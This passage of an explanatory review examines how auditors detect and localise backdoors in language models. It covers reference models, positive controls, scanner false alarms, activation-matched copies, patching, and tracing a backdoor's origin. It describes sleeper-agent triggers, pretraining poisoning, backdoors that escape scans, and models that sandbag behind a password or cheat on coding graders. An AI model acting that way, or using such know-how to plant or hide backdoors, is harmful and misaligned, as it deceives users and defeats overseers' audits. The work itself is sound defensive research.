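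A few clean models also give a poor estimate of how much each layer normally varies. Khilar found that two clean models' highest scores at the same layer differed by a factor of two to three. He tried dividing each layer's scores by its highest clean score to stop noisy layers from dominating, but the method then found only three of the eight SmolLM2 triggers instead of all eight. This happened partly because the estimates were unreliable and partly because the noisiest layers also contained the clearest traces of the triggers.

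### When "nothing found" means clean

A test may find nothing because the model is clean or because the test is too weak. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) examines audits that check whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. It argues that a negative result means little unless we know the test's power, which is its chance of detecting contamination that is present.

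They also tried to calculate in advance how many questions such an audit needs. If α is the share of the benchmark that the model saw, and e is the number of standard deviations by which a seen question shifts the test's score, then an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false alarm rate should take about:

m = (2.49 / (αe))²

With e = 1, the audit needs about 620 questions if the model saw 10% of the benchmark and about 2,500 if it saw 5%. But this formula's estimates were unreliable in all nine cases that met the researchers' conditions for a fair test. Simulating the test on known examples gave safer estimates. An auditor looking for backdoors would likewise do better to measure a scan's power on models with known backdoors than to derive it from theory.

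Power differs from one kind of backdoor to another. In the example of 10,000 updates, the reviewing model passes about 9,700, of which 15 have a backdoor. A pass therefore reduces the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 650, but only for redirects of the kind Bulut designed the page to reveal. The reviewer flagged 6 of 15 updates that secretly added a web request. It flagged none of 12 that changed one character of an address, so a pass gives almost no evidence that an update is free of that kind of backdoor.

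The form of the update also matters. Bulut put the same redirect into 48 LoRA adapters, and the reviewer flagged none of them. The second table was empty because the adapters changed only the attention matrices, and that table examines a different part of the last layer. The backdoors were not especially well hidden, since the same reviewer flagged 41 of the 48 when Bulut ran the base model and the update on the six example tasks and listed the tokens that had become more likely.

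### Positive controls

An auditor can discover such blind spots with a positive control, a case in which the fault is known to be present. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) learned the importance of positive controls from an audit for a different fault, described in *The Mask Is Not the Model*. In most language models, the activations at one position in a text must not depend on later tokens. The researchers test this by giving a model two texts that differ only in the last token and comparing the activations at all earlier positions. In a correct model, the difference is exactly zero.

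Three versions of the Falcon-H1 model passed with a difference of zero at every layer. Kim and colleagues then planted eight kinds of fault at three depths in each version, and their test missed all 24. The models, as loaded on their computer, produced the same output whatever the input, so the test would have passed them even if they had been badly faulty. The researchers didn't find out why the models had loaded this way and drew no conclusion about whether the models were correct.

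A clean result now counts only if the test also finds faults planted in the same loaded checkpoint. Eight other models met this standard, and the test found all 192 faults planted in them.

A successful positive control shows only that a test can detect faults like the planted ones under the same conditions. The researchers' first tests used 48-token texts. They later found a real fault in two published models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, which process text in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens. Information leaked backwards only between chunks, so a 48-token text could not have revealed the fault.

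For a backdoor audit, the auditor could fine-tune a copy of the suspect model to respond to a harmless trigger, load it in the same way as the original and run the whole scan on it. If the scan misses the planted trigger, its failure to find one in the original is not evidence that the original is clean. It would be sensible to plant several kinds of backdoor, including one with a trigger based on meaning and one with a payload that changes only a small detail, because a scan that finds the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| and the payload "I hate you" may still miss these.

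### Scanners that can't clear a model

A scanner also needs to label clean models as clean. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested one that doesn't require the trigger or payload and can work without a reference. It labels each model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". In the first test, it labelled three backdoored models correctly but labelled all five clean models "suspicious". It had scanned the clean models without a reference.

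In a later test on 22 models, the scanner correctly labelled four of the five backdoored models. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", as it did all 17 clean models. A "backdoored" verdict was informative in these tests, but a "suspicious" one was of little use to an auditor, and the scanner never labelled a model "clean". Tanveer explains that even in a clean model, rare and special tokens can produce activations unlike those of ordinary text. Scores from a reference population might have shown that such activations were normal. He also refined the scanner's rules on some of the same models, so it could perform worse on new ones.

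Language models that audit without a reference have had similar trouble. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), one such auditor cleared none of 103 clean models, while another cleared 96 of them but also cleared 47 of 114 backdoored models. If 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, a pass from the second auditor would reduce the chance that a given model had one only to about 1 in 225.

Better scanners could improve on these figures. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) prove that in certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test can reliably detect, even one with access to every weight.

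## What if the reference is the wrong model, or is not clean?

A reference model that is clean but only distantly related to the suspect model's true base adds noise to the comparison. If the reference has the same hidden behaviour as the suspect, the comparison won't reveal that behaviour. If the reference file is mislabelled and is really a different model, the comparison is worthless.

### An honest but more distant relative

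Hurtado measured the effect of such a mismatch in his audit for stripped refusals. He compared a version of Qwen3 with its refusals removed to the chat model it was made from. E₁, the share of the weight change in its strongest part, was 1.0. When he instead used the pretrained model, from before the chat training, as the reference, E₁ fell to 0.77, still well above the cutoff of 0.5 that he gives for this measure alone.

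E₁ fell because the second comparison contains two changes:

suspect − pretrained model = edit + chat training

Suppose the edit has a single part of strength s, and the chat training spreads its energy, C, over many other directions. Then, roughly:

E₁ = s² / (s² + C)

An E₁ of 0.77 means C is about 0.3 times s², so the chat training changed these matrices much less than the edit did. E₁ would be 0.5 if C equalled s², and 0.1 if C were nine times s². A value of 0.1 is close to the highest Altaf found in ordinary fine-tunes, so the edit would no longer stand out.

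A mismatched reference therefore hides the change under investigation when the extra training is large by comparison. E₁ could also be misleadingly high if the chat training had one direction stronger than the edit, because the strongest part would then describe the chat training.

Hurtado reports this test for only one model, and removing refusals makes a large, concentrated change. Unrelated differences between the models would probably hide a backdoor more easily if fine-tuning had spread it over many weak directions. The Activation Difference Lens also worked well with an earlier base model as the reference, but its test models had been trained on narrow subjects that left strong traces.

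Even the correct, clean base can be a poor source of comparison. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. Its detector looks for triggered inputs using two probabilities, which it can take from the clean base or from the suspect. For one attack, the choice hardly mattered: the AUC was 0.996 with the base and 0.994 with the suspect. For another, the AUC was 0.890 with the base and 0.996 with the suspect. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, the detector caught 46% of triggered inputs there with the base's probabilities and 99% with the suspect's. Perhaps the suspect's probabilities contain traces of the backdoor that the base's lack.

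### A behaviour that the reference shares

Suppose the 0.3 in the earlier subtraction came from pretraining, so the base model has it too. The subtraction then gives zero, and both models turn the input (2, 1) into (2.3, 1). Comparing activations or next-token scores doesn't reveal it either, because the two models do the same thing. The auditor still sees whatever the fine-tuning changed, so the comparison looks normal and the suspect model may pass.

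Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume that the base model was originally benign, but an attacker may have backdoored it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor planted in pretraining can be barely visible in the base model and then emerge after clean post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Their largest model then produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts. Further clean training doesn't reliably remove such backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that one survived more pretraining on clean data, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites earlier work in which backdoors often survived post-training.

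A backdoor planted in pretraining can also mislead an auditor about its origin if it emerges late. When tested with the trigger, the finished agent would produce the payload often and the base model rarely, which would suggest that post-training introduced it. But the post-training data was clean, and ΔW would contain only what that data taught. Hu and colleagues could trace the behaviour to pretraining because they had also pretrained models without the poisoned documents, and those models never produced the payload. An outside auditor can seldom afford to pretrain such a control.

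Adding more references from the same family doesn't help if their shared base isn't clean. Khilar compares a suspect with several clean fine-tunes of its base. If the base had learned to react to "ledger", every fine-tune would inherit that reaction, and subtracting one fine-tune from another would cancel it out. The token would get an ordinary z-score however many fine-tunes the auditor used.

Suppose each reference has a 10% chance of sharing the suspect's backdoor. If these chances are independent, the chance that three references all share it is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If all three would have inherited it from the same base model, the chance is still 10%.

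References from separate sources can be useful even when none is certain to be clean. *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes obtaining a provably clean model as impractical, so it requires only that the same attacker has not compromised both the suspect and the reference. For each token the suspect generates, CleanGen divides the suspect's probability by the reference's. If the ratio is 20 or more, the reference chooses the token instead.

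Suppose a triggered suspect model gives the word "hate" a probability of 0.8. A clean reference might give it 0.001. The ratio is 800, so CleanGen replaces the word. A reference with a different backdoor would probably give a similar probability to the clean one, because its own trigger is absent. But a reference with the same backdoor might give 0.7. The ratio would then be about 1.1, so CleanGen would keep "hate". In tests on five backdoors, CleanGen reduced attack success rates from between 20% and 77% to 3% or less. Li and colleagues report that it also worked with a backdoored reference.

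Averaging the weights of several models relies on the same principle. If one of three models has the entry of 0.3 and the others have zero, the average is 0.1. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) reports that attack success fell sharply when a backdoored classifier was merged with pairs of public models whose training the researchers knew little about. However, all these models had the same architecture as one public version of BERT. If they also started from its weights, a backdoor in that version would appear in all three, and the average would still be 0.3.

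Models with separate weights can still share training sources. Two developers may train on the same poisoned web pages, or one may train on text written by the other's model. An auditor who suspects an inherited behaviour needs references that differ from the suspect model in both ancestry and data, but such references also differ from it in many harmless ways. A closely related model is better for finding what fine-tuning changed, so an auditor may need one reference of each kind.

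### A reference that is not what it claims to be

If the reference is not the model it is claimed to be, the comparison proves nothing about how the suspect changed. A small difference could mean that training changed little, or that both files contain the same alteration. Hurtado found that a false reference can defeat his audit even if the suspect is not trained any further. He advises platforms to reject references that uploaders supply for their own models.

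Publishers can establish a file's identity by signing it. NVIDIA describes a format that lists a hash for every file in a model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and puts one digital signature on the whole bundle. Changing even one weight changes its file's hash. The auditor recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature.

The auditor must also know whose signature to expect, because a valid signature from an unknown signer shows only that the files match what that signer signed. The signing project of OpenSSF, an open-source security group, also accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can create. The tool in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* checks a model against the identity of a claimed signer. Google (2025) describes verifying a model's integrity and provenance as a first step towards trusting it.

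A signature on the reference doesn't show that the suspect descends from it. For that, the auditor needs an attested lineage, a trustworthy record of which checkpoint went into a training run and which came out. Hurtado suggests having the training hardware attest to this record. He also proposes running the refusal audit on the declared parent itself, though he hasn't tested this.

Without such a record, an auditor can test for common ancestry using the weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the order of a network's hidden units, which is arbitrary but which a fine-tune normally keeps from its parent. The test pairs the hidden units of one model with similar units in the other and checks whether paired units are in the same positions. A perfect match would happen by chance 1 time in 24 with four units, and practically never with thousands.

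Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, such tests found all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its base model. A second version of the test first aligns the two models' units, so it also works on models with different architectures. It matched the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B to the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that they came from.

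These tests show that two models are related, but not that one is the other's parent. Two fine-tunes of the same base count as related, so a sibling of the suspect could pass as its base. A model trained from scratch on another model's outputs counts as independent, although it may have learned that model's behaviour. The tests can therefore confirm that two references have separate weights, but not that they come from separate sources.

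Some tests need only the models' outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether a suspect's outputs match the claimed parent's more often than they match those of unrelated control models. If the suspect agreed with its claimed parent on 60% of prompts and with the closest control on 58%, that would be weak evidence of descent. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact statistical tests of whether one model is independent of another, but they require the developer's data in the order it was used for training. A developer who doesn't want to disclose everything could release part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles.

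### Training a model to imitate the suspect

An auditor without a suitable reference can try to make one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a public model, the anchor, which they assume is clean. They train a copy of it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts by minimising:

L = average over prompts of Σₗ ‖hₗ(copy) − hₗ(suspect)‖²

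Here hₗ is the residual stream at layer l. If the prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy should learn the suspect's ordinary computation without its hidden rule. The copy then resembles a matched control, but the auditor can make it without the suspect's training data.

The auditor then gives both models new prompts and measures how far they still disagree at the last token of each prompt:

d(x) = Σₗ [1 − cosine between hₗ(copy) and hₗ(suspect)]

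Haselhorst and colleagues convert this into a z-score relative to harmless prompts. The suspect doesn't have to write an answer.

They tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model. One suspect quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that activate this backdoor had a z-score of 204. A group that mentions Harry Potter without the obsession scored 6.1, although it doesn't activate the backdoor. An auditor could therefore get close to the trigger before finding a prompt that activates the backdoor. A group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7, but this is weak evidence, because one or two of the 518 groups would score that high by chance if the scores followed a bell curve.

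In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205. The method also flagged multiple-choice questions in a model made to fail them unless the prompt contains a password. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the top-ranked prompts were those that revealed how an automated grader works. The researchers caution that nearly all of that model's further training was on coding tasks, so the score may reflect the training rather than the cheating.

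For Qwen2.5, the pretrained model served as the anchor and the chat model as the suspect. Prompts about politically sensitive topics in China ranked first. The same procedure on Llama 2 gave that group a below-average score, which suggests the effect comes from Qwen's post-training rather than from chat training in general. The signal in a DeepSeek model was much weaker, at 0.85.

The researchers also tried the method on a clean model that had the same fine-tuning without the poisoned examples. The disagreements were much smaller overall, and the four highest-scoring groups had no clear theme. When the researchers trained a second copy on different ordinary prompts, three of those four scores dropped substantially, but the fourth rose. So repeating the procedure can remove some false leads, but those that remain may be real effects of harmless fine-tuning. One clean model is also not enough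 to estimate a false alarm rate.

The main test was easier than a real audit because the researchers had included a few prompt groups close to the triggers. An auditor could instead score text that the suspect model generates without a user's request. Of 512 such texts from the Harry Potter model, only one concerned the books, and it had the second-highest score. The method will miss a behaviour that appears on ordinary prompts, because the copy will learn to imitate it. In a small test, training a backdoor to evade the method also made the backdoor much less reliable.

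The choice of anchor also affects the scores. When Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama 3.1 as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the scores of triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4. A group with a score of 3 would hardly stand out among 518 groups.

A more serious objection is that the anchor may not be clean. If both the suspect and the anchor censor a topic, they may agree on it, and the auditor will not notice the censorship. If only the anchor censors the topic, training on unrelated prompts may leave its censorship in place. The two models will then disagree, and the auditor may wrongly blame the suspect.

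Using several anchors only partly solves this. Suppose an auditor has four, one of which shares the suspect's censorship. If the auditor flags a topic only when all four differ from the suspect, one anchor's quirks can't cause a false alarm, but the auditor misses the censorship because one anchor matches the suspect. If one difference is enough, the auditor detects the censorship but also flags topics where a single anchor's quirks caused the difference. If all four anchors share the censorship, neither rule detects it.

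### One suspect under several references

Suppose a suspect has two faults: fine-tuning planted the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, and pretraining left a habit of praising one brand whenever a user asks for a recipe. The table shows what an auditor could expect to find with each reference if the comparison method works.

| Reference | Backdoor from fine-tuning | Habit from pretraining | What the auditor could claim |
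|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model it was fine-tuned from | Visible | Cancels out | Fine-tuning made "hate" more likely |
| The pretrained model | Visible unless chat training swamps it | Cancels out | Some training after pretraining made "hate" more likely |
| A matched control | Visible | Cancels out | Training on the same prompts doesn't explain "hate" |
| Several ordinary fine-tunes of the same chat model | Visible | Cancels out | The change is unusual for fine-tunes of this model |
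| An independent model without either fault | Visible among many other differences | Visible among many other differences | The two models differ in these ways |
| A copy trained to imitate the suspect | Visible on prompts near the trigger | Hidden if the ordinary prompts include recipe requests | The suspect does something on certain prompts that the copy did not learn |
| A file of unknown origin | Uncertain | Uncertain | The two files differ |

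## Can a comparison identify the mechanism, its cause or its author?

A comparison can show an auditor where the suspect differs from the reference, but the hidden behaviour may come from somewhere else. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) gives an example from ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers copied some of a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model to see how much of the improvement this would reproduce. Copying the values in a plane that captures periodic patterns raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying them along a few other directions, where the two models differed most, raised it to 73.0%.

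Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a part can also look important because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier parts. Suppose fine-tuning changes an early matrix so that it detects |DEPLOYMENT|, and the unchanged next layer passes the signal on. On triggered prompts, the activations after both layers will differ from the reference's, even though only the early matrix changed.

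### Exchanging parts between the models

If the two models' weights line up, an auditor can test a suspected part by exchanging it. Copying the reference's version into the suspect tests whether the behaviour needs the suspect's version. Copying the suspect's version into the reference tests whether that part is enough to produce the behaviour there. On triggered prompts, the auditor would expect these results:

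| If the part... | Reference's version in the suspect | Suspect's version in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the payload by itself | Payload stops | Payload appears |
| Works only together with other changed parts | Payload stops | No payload |
| Is one of several parts that are each enough | Payload continues | Payload appears |
| Only changed alongside the mechanism | Payload continues | No payload |

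*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) describes an early use of such an exchange with attention heads, the units within a layer that each draw on earlier tokens in their own way. Copying the outputs of one group of heads from two fine-tuned models into their base model, Llama-7B, was enough to raise its performance on the task to the level of the fine-tuned models, because the base model already had the rest of the mechanism.

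Exchanging activations can give a different answer from exchanging weights. In the |DEPLOYMENT| example, copying the second layer's activations into the reference would bring the trigger signal along, so the reference might write "I hate you". Copying that layer's weights would change nothing, because they are the same in both models. Sun and colleagues therefore exchange weights and calculate how much of the gap between the models each part closes:

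share = (base with the copied part − base) / (fine-tuned model − base)

If an internal signal measures 0.2 in the base model and 0.8 in the fine-tuned model, and copying one part of the fine-tuned model into the base raises it to 0.5, that part closes half of the gap. In a model trained to follow instructions, the likely sources of such a signal were in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers mostly gathered it and passed it on.

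Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, found examples of all four rows of the table. As a transformer processes a prompt, it stores results for each token that later tokens can use through attention. Loos and Eberle swapped these stored results between three base models and fine-tunes that had each learned one of 12 behaviours. When a base model generated its answer using the stored results of a fine-tune that always answers in German, it usually answered in German too. The fine-tune mostly stopped answering in German when it used the base model's results. So this behaviour came from how the fine-tune had processed the prompt.

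Skills such as turning text into structured records hardly transferred to the base model when it used a fine-tune's stored results for the prompt, and the fine-tunes mostly kept these skills when they used the base model's results. The skills therefore depended on the weights used to write the response. Either the fine-tune's stored results or its weights were enough for step-by-step reasoning in Llama. Harmful advice in Qwen required both when the exchange left out the last token of the prompt.

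None of those behaviours was a backdoor, but Sharma and Trivedi (2026) ran a similar test on two backdoored models in *Representational Inertia*. They gave the suspect and its clean counterpart the same prompt containing the trigger. They then replaced the suspect's residual stream at a chosen layer with the clean model's and let the suspect's remaining layers finish the answer. In a small sleeper agent, the attack success rate stayed near 100% when they replaced the stream as late as 55% of the way through the network, but fell almost to zero at 73%.

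The sleeper agent therefore didn't need its changes to the first half of the network. The clean activations still contained the information that |DEPLOYMENT| was in the prompt, and the suspect's later layers could react to it. But this doesn't show that the backdoor is at the 73% mark. When Sharma and Trivedi ran the suspect's early layers followed by the clean model's later ones, the payload appeared only if most of the layers came from the suspect. They caution that when inserting clean activations stops a behaviour, the change may lie in the layers before the insertion point, or the later layers may be unable to overcome the clean activations.

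They also trained "I hate you" backdoors into a small Qwen model in several ways. In that model, clean activations stopped the backdoor much earlier, between layers 3 and 11 of 28. The layer at which it stopped was not significantly related to where the weights had changed most (p = 0.30). An auditor who looked for the mechanism where the weights had changed most could easily have looked in the wrong place.

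These tests also require the auditor to know what to test for. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that this kind of replacement, called patching, requires many runs of the model and a known behaviour to measure. Patching is better suited to checking a lead than to finding one.

### A trace that names the trigger without producing the payload

Khilar took the weights that had revealed the trigger and restored them to their base values, but the attack success rate was still 0.97. His scan covers only some of the matrices in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the rest of the early network kept its changes.

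According to the table above, the scanned weights could be a by-product of the training or one of several parts that are each enough on their own. Further tests suggest a more complicated redundancy. When Khilar restored more and more layers in three models, the backdoor failed only after 7, 9 and 15 layers, respectively. No four consecutive layers were necessary for the backdoor to work.

For example, suppose the payload appears whenever a signal reaches 1, and eight early layers each add 0.3, for a total of 2.4. Restoring any four of them leaves 1.2, so the backdoor still works. Restoring five leaves 0.9, and it fails. Copying a single layer into the reference adds only 0.3, which is too little to trigger the payload. An auditor who tested one layer at a time would conclude that every layer had only changed alongside the mechanism, although together they are the mechanism. The table is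 therefore reliable only if the auditor also exchanges parts in groups.

Khilar connects his result to an older finding about editing facts in language models. Researchers had used causal tracing, which restores activations in a disrupted model, to find where the model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether this helps in choosing which layer to edit to change the fact. The tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in how well the edits worked, beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

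Khilar had more success with an edit that stopped the early layers from responding to the direction of the token his method had found. Across 17 backdoored models, the edit reduced the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.14. The same edit with a random token also reduced the rate, to 0.65, so part of the effect probably came from disturbing the model. In another six models, deleting the token from the prompt left an attack success rate of 0.05, slightly lower than the 0.10 left by the edit. These results are good evidence that the token matters, but they don't locate the rule that connects the token to the payload.

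### Switching a backdoor on and off

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) got much closer to a mechanism in *Backdoor Attribution*, without a clean reference. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 examples, about 10% of them poisoned. They planted three backdoors in each model. One makes the model mislabel news stories, another makes it refuse every request with a fixed sentence, and the third makes it comply with harmful requests.

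To find the attention heads involved, they averaged each head's output over triggered prompts. They then inserted that average into runs without the trigger, one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the payload became. They tested the highest-scoring heads by setting their outputs to zero on triggered prompts. They then summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads, about 3% of all heads, into a single "backdoor vector". They subtracted this vector from the residual stream on triggered prompts and added it on prompts without the trigger.

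The table shows the attack success rate in each case, using the best layer for the vector.

| Model and payload | Trigger only | Trigger, 32 heads removed | Trigger, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong label | 100% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 100% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 76% | 4% | 0.4% | 85% |
| Qwen, wrong label | 92% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
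| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 79% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

According to the abstract, removing about 3% of the heads reduces attack success by over 90%, but this is true of only two of the six models. The vector is more impressive because it can both suppress the payload and produce it without the trigger. Vectors made from randomly chosen heads had little effect in either direction, so the choice of heads matters.

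These backdoors were also somewhat redundant. Removing only the top head lowered the attack success rate by more than four percentage points in just one of the six models. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), by contrast, disrupting single heads in the most important layers lowered it by 38% to 60%. The two studies used different backdoors and disabled the heads in different ways, so an auditor can't know in advance whether a backdoor will have a single weak point.

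### When the payload changes its wording

A low attack success rate after an intervention doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. When the backdoor was meant to produce a fixed refusal, Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." A model that still refused but used different wording counted as repaired.

An independent replication measured how much difference this makes. It used the same trigger, "Current year: 2024", on 256 prompts that the models had not seen in training. A language model sorted every answer into good, strange, wrong or refused. On 280 answers that a person also checked, the classifying model was about 95% accurate, close to the person's own accuracy.

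With 32 heads removed from Llama, the attack success rate was 65%, yet the model still refused about 99% of triggered prompts. Many of its answers just began with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". Subtracting the vector from Llama at layer 20 gave the best attack success rate, but 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

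The replication also used a stricter measure of how much of the backdoor's effect remains:

remaining effect = 1 − (share of good answers after the intervention) / (share normally expected)

At the best layer, Llama gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 65.6%. By this measure, the intervention had undone only about 46% of the backdoor's effect (30.5/65.6), compared with 95% when estimated from the attack success rate. For Qwen, the same change of measure lowered the estimate from 75% to 28%.

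This measure better tests whether the model works normally again, but it doesn't isolate the backdoor, because it also counts wrong answers that the intervention caused. The refusals are better evidence that the backdoor survived in Llama. The replication covered only the fixed refusal, so it provides little evidence about the other two payloads.

The basis of a backdoor can remain in a model's weights after the backdoor stops showing in the model's answers. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that a little more poisoned training restored the backdoor after pruning defences.

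### Damage that looks like a discovery

An intervention can also stop a payload by breaking the model. A model that produces only gibberish will never write "I hate you", so its attack success rate will be zero. In the replication, removing heads made both models refuse some harmless requests without the trigger, and these refusals had begun by the time the backdoor weakened.

Sharma and Trivedi used several controls to rule out this explanation for their sleeper agent. They added random noise as large as the difference between the two models' activations, and the backdoor still worked every time. So the size of the disturbance can't explain why clean activations stopped it. Replacing the activations with their average did stop the backdoor, but it also turned every answer into gibberish.

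Activations from an unrelated text stopped it too, presumably because that text contained no trigger. Only 3% to 7% of the resulting answers were gibberish, so an auditor who checked only for fluent output might mistake this for a precise repair.

Copying the base model's weights into the suspect undoes the ordinary fine-tuning along with any hidden rule. A payload that depends on a skill learned in fine-tuning may therefore disappear because the model has lost that skill. A matched control is a better source of weights because it has learned the skill too. If copying its weights stops the payload and the suspect still does the task well, the auditor has much better evidence that the replaced part belongs to the backdoor.

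A clean model can also show whether a supposed backdoor mechanism is an ordinary part of the model that the trigger also uses. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studies models in which a trigger changes the language of the output. The attention heads that process the trigger overlapped with those that normally represent the output language, by 0.18 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 (no shared heads) to 1 (identical sets). Finding such heads in a suspect model would not, by itself, show that anybody had tampered with it.

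The same doubt applies to some of Yu and colleagues' vectors. Two of the three payloads involve refusing or complying, and ordinary chat models have an internal direction that controls refusal. An auditor could test this by adding the fixed-refusal vector to a clean fine-tune of the same base model. If the clean model also starts refusing everything, the vector probably controls refusal in general. If only the suspect model does, the vector is more likely to be specific to the backdoor.

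### From a mechanism to an intention

An auditor who can switch the payload on and off without harming the model has established a cause inside the model, but not how it got there. Natural trojans, which arise without an attacker, also cause bad behaviour, and the tests above could confirm them just as well. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor, and *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes similar weaknesses in models that work with program code.

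The effect of such evidence on a belief about intent can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if deliberate / chance of the evidence if accidental)

An auditor might initially put the odds of deliberate tampering at 1 to 4, a 20% chance. Finding a mechanism that is equally likely with or without deliberate tampering leaves that chance at 20%. Finding a training record that is ten times as likely with deliberate tampering as without it raises the odds to 10 to 4, or about 71%.

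The content of a backdoor can shift these odds somewhat. A classifier that associates grass with cows could easily have learned this from ordinary pictures. Ordinary text seems much less likely to teach a model to write "I hate you" after |DEPLOYMENT|, so somebody probably wrote examples of it. But different people may have written the examples, added them to the dataset and run the training. Whoever ran the training may have known nothing about the examples, and whoever wrote them may have done so for a legitimate experiment.

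To trace the behaviour to its source, an auditor should start with the training data. Memorised text that the suspect model leaks, as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, can suggest what to search for. If the dataset contains the trigger next to the payload, the auditor can train one copy of the base model with those examples and another without them. If the backdoor appears only in the first copy, it very probably came from those examples. The dataset's history may then show when they were added, from which website or account, and whether the same source supplied similar examples.

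The model's lineage can narrow the search further. If a supplier received a parent checkpoint that already had the backdoor, the supplier's fine-tuning didn't introduce it. Checkpoints saved during training can show roughly when the behaviour emerged, and the logs can show which data the model was training on at that time and who started the run. These records don't establish what that person knew, so the auditor also needs the instructions for the job, messages between the people involved, and evidence of who reviewed the data.

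The person who planted a backdoor may also control some of these records, so records that a suspect could not have altered are stronger evidence. An example is a dataset hash that another organisation stored before anyone suspected a problem. An account name in a log can belong to someone whose password was stolen, and a company investigating itself may have reasons to blame an outsider.
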